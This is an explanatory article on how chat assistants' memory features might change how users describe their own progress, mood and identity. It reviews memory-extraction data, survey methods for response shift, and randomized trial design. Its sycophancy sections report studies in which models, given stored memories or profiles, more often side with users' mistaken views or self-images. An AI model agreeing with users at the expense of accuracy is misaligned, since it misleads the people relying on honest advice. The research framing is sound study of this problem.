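# Measuring whether an assistant's memory changes how users describe themselves over months

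## What would it mean for an assistant's memory to change what users say about themselves?

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer requests using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more. Until 2024, ChatGPT started every conversation without information from earlier ones. The main assistants now have memory, which is information kept from a user's past conversations and supplied to the assistant in later ones. For example, a user who mentioned a bad knee in March can ask for a training plan in June and get one that spares the knee.

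An assistant with memory also shows users descriptions of themselves. A reply may mention that someone has struggled with running since the spring, or tends to be hard on herself, and she reads this while forming her own view of how things are going. When a doctor, researcher or friend later asks how she is doing, her answer is a self-report, which is anything a person says about their own progress, mood or identity, in a rating or in words. If memory has changed what she says, the answer no longer means quite what it would have meant before, even if every remembered detail is true.

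A change in how users describe themselves is not necessarily harmful. People forget much of what they have done, and reminding a user that they completed eleven runs may make a gloomy self-description more accurate. Whether or not the change is harmful, detecting it requires knowing what happens to a remark between when a user types it and when the assistant brings it up again.

### One remark, three months later

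Suppose a user types "I failed my run again" in March. The steps in this example follow what the companies say about their products.

The software first has to extract something worth keeping. Claude saves individual topics during the conversation, whether or not the user asks it to remember them, according to Anthropic's help page *How does Claude's memory work*. ChatGPT's original version, from April 2024, also wrote short notes mid-conversation, called saved memories, and relied on strong cues such as the word "remember". OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* describes a background process that has largely replaced those notes. The process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, goes through many past chats and synthesizes a current picture of the user. A first version of it ran alongside the saved notes from April 2025.

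By this point selection has already happened twice. The user wrote on the evening the run went badly but sent no message after three good runs that month, and the software then kept this remark and passed over most of the others. The software also rewords the remark when it saves it. The new entry might read "User is struggling to keep up with running", which turns a remark about one evening into a description of an ongoing problem. Perhaps "failed" meant stopping at four kilometres out of five, and "again" meant for the second time.

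The next step is the summary. In April the user complains about a missed deadline, and in May about a language course she has dropped. A process that condenses many chats into one summary could reasonably produce "User finds it hard to stick to goals", a sentence she never wrote. OpenAI stresses that the new system also revises memories over time. In its example, a note about going to Singapore in July later becomes a note about having gone. But a bad patch with running, unlike a trip, has no set end date, so the software is unlikely to record that it is over unless the user says so.

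The result is kept in the memory store, which holds the saved entries, summaries or past chats that the assistant draws on. One remark can be stored there in several forms. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

In June the user asks whether to sign up for a ten-kilometre race. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the whole history for every reply, so there is another selection, this time by relevance to the question. The entry about struggling fits well. An April chat about new shoes, in which she mentioned in passing that she had just run her fastest five kilometres, may not come up. The reply begins, "Since staying consistent with running has been hard for you this spring, I'd start with a gentler plan." Nothing in it is false. If someone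 asks her that evening how her running has gone, she answers with that sentence fresh in mind.

### What users can see and change

ChatGPT users can open a memory summary, correct it in their own words, or mark an item "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references but leaves the original source in place. They can also turn memory off, return to the older list of saved memories where that option exists, or start a temporary chat, which creates no memories and can be used with or without existing ones. A Sources button below some replies shows which past chats or notes contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details and that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a reply.

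According to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude's memory is on by default for individual users on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but saving sensitive topics is off by default. Each project has a separate memory. Searching old chats has its own switch, and Anthropic says each search is shown as a step in the conversation. Other companies' assistants can draw on more kinds of data. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that Gemini can use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram.

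Some features go further and exist to retell a user's history. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes a yearly recap that works only for people who have both saved memories and chat history switched on.

These controls matter to researchers as much as to users, because a study of memory has to turn it on for some people and off for others. But turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't delete past chats, and the software may build new memories from them if the user turns it back on. Deleting memories has also been unreliable, at least in the past. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes July 2025 tests by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology in which deleted memories sometimes resurfaced.

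### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

The imaginary runner shows where selection and rewording could enter. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of each occurs in real accounts. The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant had used the right of access under the GDPR, the European data-protection law, to get a copy of their ChatGPT history, and had donated it. The files record each time ChatGPT wrote to its memory, so the researchers could pair each entry with the message that triggered it. The 80 files contained 2,050 entries, all from 65 of the participants.

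Only 84 of these entries, about 4%, followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. The system created the other 96% without such a request. The researchers looked for requests by searching for trigger words, which would have missed unusually phrased ones, so the share created without a request may be slightly lower than 96%.

Just over half the entries (52%) contained psychological information, meaning a wish, plan, feeling, belief or other mental state. One recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the entries, and its labels matched those of two human readers 93% of the time on a sample. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded desires and 14% recorded emotions. This is roughly what OpenAI intends, since its policy favours durable details over short-lived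 ones. It matters for self-reports because a memory that holds many of a person's past desires but few of their day-to-day feelings lends itself to replies that measure the person against old goals.

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said. They measured this by how many of the words in an entry also occur in a comparison text. For the 84% figure, that text included the user's earlier memories as well as the conversation. The overlap was 63% when they compared entries only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, and 47% with the triggering message alone. They suspect that older memories help to shape newer ones, which is how a description like "struggling with running" could become more fixed over a spring.

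They also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some of the unsupported entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. The inferences are mostly small. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", the assistant stored "User likes Nirvana". When another wanted cheap meals for more energy, it recorded that he wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet.

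The entry about the runner would pass both tests because it stays close to her words and follows from them. But it leaves out her good runs, and comparing it with a chat log can't reveal events that were never in the log. The donated entries also come from the list of saved memories, so the figures describe ChatGPT's older mechanism and may not hold for the background summaries of 2026.

### Three kinds of self-report and three routes to a shift

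Users can be asked about their progress ("How well has your training gone over the past month, from 0 to 10?"), their mood ("How often have you felt low in the past two weeks?") or their identity ("How well does 'I finish what I start' describe you?"). Their answers differ in how open they are to influence, because some are easier to check than others. Data from a running watch could settle part of the question about training, but there are fewer records of low mood. To answer the identity question, people have to sum up many years with hardly anything to look up, so a ready-made summary from elsewhere might be most welcome here.

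An assistant's memory could affect any of these answers by changing which events users recall. When people are asked about the past month, they don't review it day by day. They think of a few episodes and judge from those, and an episode the assistant mentioned that morning is more likely to be among them. This effect depends on which events the assistant has stored, however it words its reply.

An assistant's memory could also change the words users choose without changing what they recall. The user may remember exactly the same runs as before but now describe them as "inconsistent", where she might have said "tired". People do seem willing to accept an assistant's description of them. When Jain and colleagues had two models write a short paragraph guessing each participant's personality from two weeks of chats, participants mostly rated the result somewhat or very accurate. The descriptions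 may have been accurate, but people also tend to recognize themselves in vague and friendly descriptions, and accuracy ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The remaining way memory can change what users say about themselves is by making the assistant more likely to agree with them. Suppose a user wrote in March that she has no discipline. In June she says something similar, and the assistant agrees more readily than it would have without the March remark in its input. She then hears her own earlier opinion as if it came from someone else. This can happen just as easily with a flattering self-image.

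The ChatGPT entries show only what could affect users' recall and wording, not whether it does. Researchers have run proper experiments on agreement, but they tested models rather than the people who use them.

### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it sides with the user at the expense of accuracy or honest advice. Most tests of this use a single question with no conversation history. To collect real histories, Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State had 38 American college students use the study's chatbot in place of their usual assistant for two weeks. The students made 90 queries each on average.

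The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all ones in which users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They rewrote the stories so that any student might have told them, ended each with a version of "Was I wrong?", and gave them to five models. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile, a short description of the student that software had generated from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the writer had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and agreed with the majority of three human readers on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

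The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context, and then the change in percentage points that each kind of context brought.

| Model | No context | With past conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

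In three of the five models, the profile increased agreeableness far more than the conversations it came from. This may be relevant to memory features, which typically supply a profile. But the researchers wrote the profiles with their own prompt and added an instruction to personalize the reply, and they suspect that the instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. A product with a different instruction could do better or worse. Two models also became more agreeable when the researchers filled their input with unrelated synthetic chats (by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports Jain's interpretation that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. In a study that compares long histories with empty ones, an effect of length would look like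 an effect of memory.

The same students also compared pairs of short political explanations, one written with their conversations as context and one without. Context alone made no significant difference. The explanations moved closer to a student's politics only when the model had inferred them correctly, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested memory software more directly in *Recalling Too Well*. They work at Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses. Their benchmark, MIST, starts from 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality that have an accepted answer. For each question, one model wrote a mistaken view that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer, and two more models acted out a short chat in which a user voiced that view. The researchers fed the chat to one of three commercial memory systems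 (Mem0, MemOS and Zep), gave the resulting memories to a fresh model and asked it the question. They counted the questions that the model had answered correctly with no context but now got wrong in the direction of the user's view.

In MIST, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when given the whole chat. When given memories from the same chat instead, it switched on 41.2% with Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. On science and medicine questions, the rates stayed below 4% in every condition. A question about one's own self-discipline is closer to a moral judgement than to a chemistry problem, so the higher rates are probably the relevant ones here, though every user in MIST was simulated.

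The team attributes the larger effect of a few extracted notes, compared with the full conversation, to extraction keeping the user's claim and dropping what surrounded it. Under Mem0, the results were almost the same whether the simulated assistant had supported the mistaken view (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%), because the objection rarely reached the store. Simon Willison, a software developer, had noticed in September 2025 that ChatGPT's chat-history memory left out the assistant's own replies. He was relieved that a bad reply would not contaminate the next chat, but the same omission also loses good corrections.

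A retraction by the user did help. When the simulated user conceded the point, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. By that logic, a runner who writes "actually, I was too hard on myself" leaves a very different memory store from one who just stops complaining, which is what people mostly do.

Accurate memories also influence the model's answers. When the simulated user held the correct view, models moved to the right answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong. GPT-5.2 misses only about ten of the 200 moral questions unaided, so its percentage is based on very few cases, but the direction is clear enough. The effect also depends on how the memory is designed. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with prose summaries that recorded both speakers, the rate on moral questions dropped from 41.0% to 12.8%. A simpler fix, which passed the assistant's turns to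 Mem0 as though the user had written them, lowered the rate to 20.3%. But Mem0 then often recorded the mistake and its correction together as one conflicted opinion of the user's, which made the assistant's view part of the stored description of the user.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them invented sets of memories followed by questions that called for an objective answer. On the 200 items about sycophancy, the median model failed 97.8% of the time. The mean failure rate was highest, at 94.9%, for identity validation, where the question prompts the model to affirm how the user sees themselves. The other two categories were close behind at about 92%. The team searched for combinations of memory and question that would make models fail, and counted an item as failed if even one of three replies was bad. The results therefore show that the failure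 exists in nearly every model tested, but they don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Memory-driven drift

None of these experiments asked people to describe themselves afterwards. To say that memory changed how people describe themselves, we need to define the change. Memory-driven drift is the part of a change in a user's self-reports over time that would not have occurred if the same user had used the same assistant without memory over the same months.

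Write *Y*₀ for the rating a user gives at the start, *Y*ₜ(with) for the rating after *t* months of using an assistant with memory, and *Y*ₜ(without) for the rating the same user would have given after the same *t* months without it. Then

drift = *Y*ₜ(with) − *Y*ₜ(without).

A before-and-after study observes something else:

*Y*ₜ(with) − *Y*₀ = drift + [*Y*ₜ(without) − *Y*₀].

The term in brackets is every change that would have happened without the memory. The runner may really have become slower, or the weather may have turned hot. People who start using an assistant during a bad period often feel better months later, whatever they use. Answering the same questionnaire repeatedly can change the answers, and so can response shift, a change in the standards a person applies to the same question. Talking to an assistant may also have effects that don't depend on its memory.

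Suppose the runner rates her progress 6 in March and 4 in June. If she would have said 5 in June without memory, the drift is −1, and memory has lowered her self-rating. If an injury would have brought her down to 3 without memory, the drift is +1, and memory has kept her rating from falling further. The recorded ratings are the same in both cases, so they can't show which case is hers. The same runner can't be observed both with and without memory over the same months, so *Y*ₜ(without) has to be estimated from other people or other periods, most credibly through random assignment.

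If someone's assistant has had memory on by default for a year, their March rating may already include some drift, and a study that starts then can measure only what memory adds afterward.

The definition is also deliberately broad about causes. If the assistant remembers the runner's bad knee and suggests a better plan that helps her run farther, her higher rating is memory-driven drift, since it would not have occurred without memory. A rating that rises because the assistant kept agreeing that she was doing well also counts. The rating is the same in both cases, so we need other evidence to tell whether she changed or only her answers did.

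## How can a real change be told apart from a change in how people answer?

Comparing users whose assistant has memory with users whose assistant lacks it can reveal drift in how they describe themselves, but not whether they changed or only their standards did. Nakonezny and Rodgers explain that a change in standards becomes a bias when the treatment under study causes it. If memory makes users judge themselves more strictly, ratings will fall only in the group with memory, even though nobody in it has got worse. That fall is still drift caused by memory, but it isn't evidence that the users declined.

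Health researchers face this problem when patients with life-threatening diseases report a stable or even improving quality of life. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) argued in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* that adapting to illness changes a patient's standards, values and idea of what quality of life is, a change they called response shift.

### Three forms of response shift

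The first form is recalibration, a change in the standard behind the numbers. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who rates chronic back pain 5 out of 10, with 10 as the worst pain imaginable. After a kidney stone, the patient rates the same back pain 3, because they can now imagine something much worse. Ratings of progress can change in the same way. In March, a runner thinks two runs a week is good and rates herself 7. If her assistant keeps mentioning the month in which she ran four times a week, she may start comparing herself with that month, and by September she may rate two runs a week only 5.

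Reprioritization is a change in how much weight someone gives each part of a judgement. Someone deciding how well "I finish what I start" describes him might think about his job, his hobbies and his family. He finishes nearly everything at his job but never asks his assistant for help with it, so the assistant has hardly any notes about it. It has plenty about hobbies he abandoned. After months of replies that mention those hobbies, he may give hobbies more weight in his answer, although he finishes and abandons as much as ever.

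In reconceptualization, the thing being rated comes to mean something else. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* gives the example of psychiatric patients who had never thought of bodily symptoms as part of depression before treatment. An assistant could have a similar effect by remarking, correctly, that a user tends to sleep badly in weeks when he feels low. The next time a questionnaire asks about his mood, he might count his sleep too.

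Researchers disagree about whether these three forms are response shift or only ways in which it comes about. Vanier and colleagues take the second view and define response shift by its result: the observed change is not fully explained by the change in the thing that the questionnaire is meant to measure. In simplified notation, response shift is present when

P(observed change | real change) ≠ P(observed change | real change, other variables).

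Here the other variable would be memory. If many users' running improved by the same amount, but those whose assistant has memory report a different improvement from those whose assistant doesn't, something besides running is affecting their ratings. The definition excludes answers unrelated to what the question means, such as a kind answer given because the user likes the assistant. It also excludes real improvements that memory helped bring about, although these count as drift.

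The formula is hard to use because it needs the real change as an input. Where no independent record supplies it, researchers have to rely on self-reports alone. The methods below are attempts to do this.

### Rating the starting point again

Howard, Ralph and colleagues introduced the term "response shift" in education research in 1979, after a puzzling result that Vanier and colleagues recount. People rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard's team suspected that the participants' standard for what counts as dogmatic had changed. They proposed adding a then-test, in which people rate how they are now and immediately afterwards rate how they were at the start. Because people make both ratings in the same sitting, the ratings should share a standard, and the difference between them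 should show the change without the shift in standard.

Suppose a man learning the guitar rates his progress 5 out of 10 when a study begins. At month six he rates it 7 and, looking back, rates his starting point 3.

- Observed change: 7 − 5 = 2
- Then-test change: 7 − 3 = 4
- Apparent recalibration: 3 − 5 = −2

The observed change is the sum of the other two figures, 4 + (−2) = 2. On Howard's reading, the man has improved by 4 points. He overrated himself at the start, perhaps because he didn't yet know what good playing involves. He now rates himself by a stricter standard, so the observed change is only half of his improvement.

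The correction can also make a measured improvement smaller. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rates his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. On reflection, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6, which cuts the improvement from 3 points to 1.

The guitarist may now say 3 because of his assistant's reminders. Suppose the assistant stored "User is struggling with barre chords" and "User is frustrated with slow progress" in the first month and has mentioned them several times since. When the study asks what he was like at the start, he thinks of these episodes. His standard may not have changed, in which case he would have said 5 again without the reminders.

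The then-test is therefore an outcome of memory, and using it to correct for response shift can create an effect that isn't there. Write *R* for the rating that a user gives the starting point when looking back. The effect of memory on the then-test change is

[*Y*ₜ(with) − *R*(with)] − [*Y*ₜ(without) − *R*(without)] = drift − [*R*(with) − *R*(without)].

If the guitarist would have rated himself 7 at month six with or without memory, the drift is 0. But memory has lowered *R* from 5 to 3, so in the corrected analysis memory appears to add 2 points of improvement. An assistant that mostly recalled early successes would raise *R* and make memory look harmful.

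The reminders may also have made him more accurate. Perhaps he really was a 3 and had forgotten how badly the first weeks went. The lower number would then come from better information about the past, not a new standard, so subtracting it as recalibration would still be wrong. All of these cases produce the same three numbers.

### The study-skills programme that didn't raise grades

People can remember their starting point as lower than it was, even when no assistant is involved. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills programme or a waiting list. All the students rated their study skills at the outset. After the programme, both groups rated their skills again and tried to recall their first ratings.

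The students from the programme remembered their first ratings as lower than they had been. Those on the waiting list made no systematic error, so ordinary forgetting can't account for the difference. The programme group also reported more improvement and expected better exam results than the waiting-list group, but their grades were no better. Six months later, they remembered their grades from the period of the programme as better than they were.

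Grades are a rough measure of study skills, so a programme could teach something useful without raising them. The error in recall is harder to dismiss, because Conway and Ross could compare the recalled ratings with the original ones.

Ross explained such errors by what he called implicit theories of change. As Vanier and colleagues summarize the idea, people don't retrieve a past state directly. They infer it from how they are now and whether they believe they have changed. Someone who expects to have improved but hasn't will conclude that he must have been worse before. An assistant could supply that belief with a single sentence, such as "You've come a long way since April." If it instead reminds him that he called his playing "a solid 5" in April, it leaves him less room to revise his view of how he played then.

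Conway and Ross explain the pattern that Howard found differently. In both studies, people looking back placed their starting point lower than they had at the time. Howard attributes this to a better standard of judgment, while Conway and Ross think people revised their memory of the past. Conway and Ross also asked students to recall a number they had given, whereas a then-test asks people to judge their old selves afresh. Asking for recall should help separate the two explanations, because a wrongly recalled number is an error whatever standard a person holds. But Vanier and colleagues cite a counterargument by Collins and others, who treat recall errors as a sign of response shift because people who now use the scale differently can no longer reconstruct their earlier answers. Asking both questions would therefore be more informative than using only a then-test, but it still couldn't fully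 separate memory from standards.

### Is the first rating any better?

Defenders of the then-test reply that the original rating has faults of its own. Beginners may know too little to judge their own level. *Retrospective Pretest*, a guide to evaluating professional training, cites Howard's finding that looking back gave more accurate ratings in such cases. *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data* (Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen, 2011) notes other sources of error that a then-test can help expose, including an unusual state of mind on the day of the first rating and a wish to make a certain impression. Both seem likely among people who start using an assistant during a crisis.

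The critics accept that response shift exists, but *Back to the future* says that it doesn't always occur and that replacing the first rating with a then-test often creates new problems. For example, Global Family Research Project's *The Retrospective Pretest* describes workshop participants who say they learned something, whether or not they did, to make the people who ran the workshop look good. The guide still says a then-test is better than no measure of the starting point. This matters for assistants because many users had memory switched on long before any researcher asked them a question.

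The layout of the survey also affects then-test ratings. Nimon and colleagues compared four designs and found that these ratings agreed best with established benchmarks when the questions about now and about the start were on separate surveys. Presumably, people who see the two questions side by side are more likely to report a difference.

This defence does not justify using the then-test as a correction in a study of assistant memory, because it assumes that the user's later viewpoint is better informed, and here the assistant has helped to form that viewpoint. The then-test is still useful as a separate result. If users whose assistant has memory rate their starting point lower than comparable users whose assistant does not, memory has changed how they see their past, even if the two groups' current ratings match.

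### Looking for the shift inside a questionnaire

Another approach needs no looking back. It relies on questionnaires with several items about the same thing and checks whether the items still hang together as they did at the start. Suppose a mood questionnaire asks how cheerful, energetic, calm and interested in things a person has felt. The researcher assumes that one underlying quantity, mood, influences all four answers. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* gives the standard equation for the answer to item *i* at time *t*:

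*y*ᵢₜ = λᵢₜ · η*ₜ* + τᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here η is the person's mood, which nobody observes directly. The loading λ is how strongly the item responds to mood, the intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is error. If the energy item has a loading of 1 and an intercept of 2, someone with a mood of 4 should answer about 6. If the intercept later drops to 1, someone with the same mood should answer about 5.

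Longitudinal measurement invariance means that the loadings and intercepts stay the same over time, so a given mood leads to the same expected answers in March and September. A loading is the slope of the line relating mood to the expected answer, and an intercept is the line's height at zero. Researchers usually test the loadings first because, when two lines have different slopes, the gap between them changes with mood, so comparing intercepts is of little use until the slopes match.

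In 2005, the psychometrician Frans Oort turned these tests into a method for detecting response shift. The researcher first fits the equation to both occasions and lets the loadings and intercepts differ. The next step, described in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, is to require all of them to be equal across the two occasions. If the model now fits the data clearly worse, something has shifted, and the researcher checks the items one by one to find where. The interpretation depends on which kind of value changed.

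| What differs between the occasions | What Oort's method infers |
|---|---|
| An item's loading is zero on one occasion but not the other | Reconceptualization: the item has left or joined the concept |
| An item's loading is larger or smaller, but never zero | Reprioritization: the item counts for more or less |
| An item's intercept | Recalibration: the same state gets a different answer |
| An item's error variance | Recalibration that affects parts of the scale unequally |

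Finally, the method splits the change in each item into a part due to change in the underlying quantity and a part due to response shift. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* calls the first part true change.

In a study of heart patients, *Response shift after coronary revascularization*, requiring equality over time worsened the model's fit (p = 0.027), and a search for the cause found two shifts. Limits on everyday activities had become more important to physical health, and patients rated their vitality lower than their underlying health would predict. Both effects were small (0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations). Their individual p-values were 0.014 and 0.013, but the model had 14 equality restrictions that could have failed, and neither result would pass a strict correction for 14 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.004. The overall test gives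 some protection against mistaking noise for a shift, as does the requirement in *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* that a detected shift also make theoretical sense.

That paper used data from three randomized trials, and the researchers checked whether each shift appeared in both the treated and the control groups. This check is worth copying in a study of memory, where a shift that appears in both groups probably comes from answering the same questions twice or from the passage of time. A shift that appears only in the group with memory may be drift.

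### A shift that touches every item

Oort's method finds a shift only if some items move relative to others. Suppose an assistant keeps telling a user, in general terms, that he is doing well, and he becomes more generous in all his answers. Let every intercept rise by *c* times the item's loading. Then

λᵢ · η + (τᵢ + *c*λᵢ) = λᵢ · (η + *c*) + τᵢ.

Someone whose standards have softened but whose mood is unchanged can answer every item just as they would if their mood had improved by *c* and their standards had stayed the same. No amount of data from the questionnaire can distinguish these two cases, and Oort's method would report all of *c* as true change.

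A shift in most of the items is nearly as bad. If answers about cheerfulness, calm and interest each rise by one point while answers about energy don't change, mood may be unchanged and people may be applying looser standards to the first three items. Or mood may have improved by one point and the standard for energy may have become stricter. With equal loadings, both explanations fit the averages equally well, but a search that frees one item at a time will lead to the second because it needs only one exception.

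*Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* treats passing the tests as sufficient evidence that differences in a questionnaire's average scores reflect differences in the quantity itself. That may be a reasonable working assumption after an injury, which affects some parts of life much more than others. It is riskier for an assistant, whose remarks can bear on every item at once. The tests might detect the effect of a remark about sleep, which could change the answers to a single item, but miss the effect of "you've been having a hard time lately."

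The method also needs several items, so it can't be applied to a single rating of progress from 0 to 10. It assumes that an underlying quantity causes the answers, as when low mood makes people feel both less cheerful and less interested. Progress is often instead made up of the things being measured, such as hours practised and songs learned, which need not rise and fall together. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* raises this problem for health questionnaires.

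Averages can also hide shifts. If memory makes half the users stricter and the other half more lenient by the same amount, the average intercept doesn't move. Rapkin and Schwartz raise a related objection in *Advancing quality-of-life research by deepening our understanding of response shift*. They argue that response shift, as first defined, is a change in an individual's thinking, and that only methods that ask about that thinking capture it fully.

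### Rating a stranger on the same scale

A shift in how people answer all items would show up if they also rated something that couldn't have changed. Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people, serve this purpose. Gary King and colleagues introduced them in 2004 to compare countries. In their surveys, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had recently voted its long-ruling party out of power. Respondents also rated how much say several fictional characters had. When King's team compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the characters, the order of the two countries reversed.

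The same idea works over time. Suppose the guitarist reads about Maria, who planned twelve practice sessions last month, managed eight and can play two songs slowly. He rates her progress 6 at the start and 4 at month six. Her description hasn't changed, so his standard has apparently become stricter by 2 points. He rates himself 5 and then 7, which places him below her at first and above her later. This comparison uses only the order of the ratings, and it suggests that his reported improvement is more than a change in standards.

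The vignette method makes two assumptions. Respondents must judge the character by the same standard as themselves (response consistency), and they must understand the description in the same way each time (vignette equivalence). Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both in 2011 on older people in England, using more objective measures of physical and mental functioning. They rejected both assumptions, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

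Response consistency looks especially doubtful when an assistant is involved, because its memories are about the user and not about Maria. If the assistant often says that eight sessions is a real achievement given everything else he has had to deal with, he may become more lenient with himself but stay as strict as ever with her. His rating of Maria would then hold steady, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that his standards hadn't changed. Memory could also alter which of his own practice sessions he thinks of, and his rating of Maria can't reveal that either. Researchers can partly address these problems by writing a vignette from a record of the user's own first month, changing the name and details, and checking whether he judges this "stranger" as he judges himself.

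### Asking people how they reached their answer

Rapkin and Schwartz favour asking people about appraisal, their term for the thinking that leads from a question to an answer. One part of appraisal is the standard of comparison. A patient might compare today's pain with the worst she has ever had, or with what her doctor told her to expect. Another part is which experiences she considers and how she weighs them, and a third is what she takes the question to be about. According to *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, changes in these three parts correspond roughly to recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization.

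This suits a study of memory because an assistant is most likely to affect these steps. After rating his progress, the guitarist could write down which occasions he thought of and what he compared himself with. If he names the barre chords and the frustration of the first month, researchers can check whether the assistant had stored both and whether it had mentioned them to him.

Interviews of this sort tend to find response shift. *Response shifting*, a review of qualitative health research, covers 14 studies, and researchers inferred response shift in all of them. Recalibration often involved comparing oneself with an earlier state of health, a kind of comparison that an assistant with memory can prompt. But such a uniform result may mean that the interviews indicate response shift even where there is none. People also don't always know what shaped their judgement. By September, the guitarist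 may think that a phrase he first read in an assistant's reply in April is his own opinion, and he would then have no reason to mention where it came from.

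## What does switching memory on or off at random establish?

A randomized trial can detect an assistant's influence even if the guitarist has forgotten where his opinion of his playing came from. Researchers randomly assign each participant to use an assistant with or without memory, and later compare how the two groups describe themselves. In a large trial, other influences on their ratings over the months roughly balance between the groups, so a difference too big to be chance comes from the assignment.

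Without random assignment, the groups may differ from the start. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MEM-STRESS*, compared two stress-support chatbots over four weeks with 60 adults. Both chatbots kept summaries of earlier conversations, and one also remembered data from a ring that tracks sleep and heart rate, so the study compares more memory with less. Which chatbot people got depended partly on which of two flyers they had answered, and one flyer advertised the chance to wear a smart ring. People who respond to that may be fitter, or keener on tracking themselves, than people who don't.

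### The effect of being assigned to memory

Let *Z* be 1 for a user assigned to memory and 0 for a user assigned to none. The intention-to-treat effect on self-ratings after *t* months is

ITT = E[*Y*ₜ(*Z* = 1) − *Y*ₜ(*Z* = 0)],

where *Y*ₜ(*Z* = 1) is the rating a user would give if assigned to memory, *Y*ₜ(*Z* = 0) is the rating the same user would give if assigned to none, and E is the average over all participants. *The role of assignment in defining and identifying causal effects* (2024) defines the effect in this way, leaving people free to do what they like after the assignment. To estimate it, researchers subtract one group's mean rating from the other's. Every user counts in the group she started in, even if she was supposed to have memory and turned it off on the second day.

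If nobody drops out, this subtraction needs essentially no further assumptions, according to Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*. If the researchers also control the memory setting, so that everyone keeps the one they were assigned, the intention-to-treat effect is the average drift caused by memory.

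Like drift, the trial's estimate combines everything that follows from having memory, from better advice to the longer conversations people may have when they don't need to repeat themselves, without separating these effects.

The measured effect of switching memory on or off includes users' reactions to the assignment itself. Murray, Swanson and Hernán (2019), in *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials*, point out that when participants know which group they are in, the intention-to-treat effect can differ from zero even if the treatment does nothing. A user who learns that her assistant will remember her might choose her words more carefully, or start reflecting on her life, before it has recalled anything. For a company deciding whether to switch memory on by default, this total effect is probably the right quantity, since its users will also know about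 the feature. Finding out whether the assistant's reminders change self-descriptions requires a narrower comparison.

The measured effect also depends on how many people stick with their assignment. In a large trial of hormone therapy after menopause that Murray and colleagues cite, only 58% of the women assigned to hormones were still taking them at six years. The intention-to-treat analysis found a 25% increase in breast cancer risk, while an analysis that estimated the effect of taking the treatment as instructed found a 68% increase. A memory trial in which many users change the setting back will likewise understate the effect of keeping memory on.

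Dropping everyone who changed the setting doesn't solve this problem. Hernán and colleagues stress that the effect among people who followed the protocol is not the same as the effect if everyone had followed it. A user who is upset by reminders of her failures is especially likely to turn memory off. If the researchers drop users like her, the memory group will be left with people who didn't mind what they read, and memory's effect on how users describe themselves will look more favorable than it is.

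### When to switch

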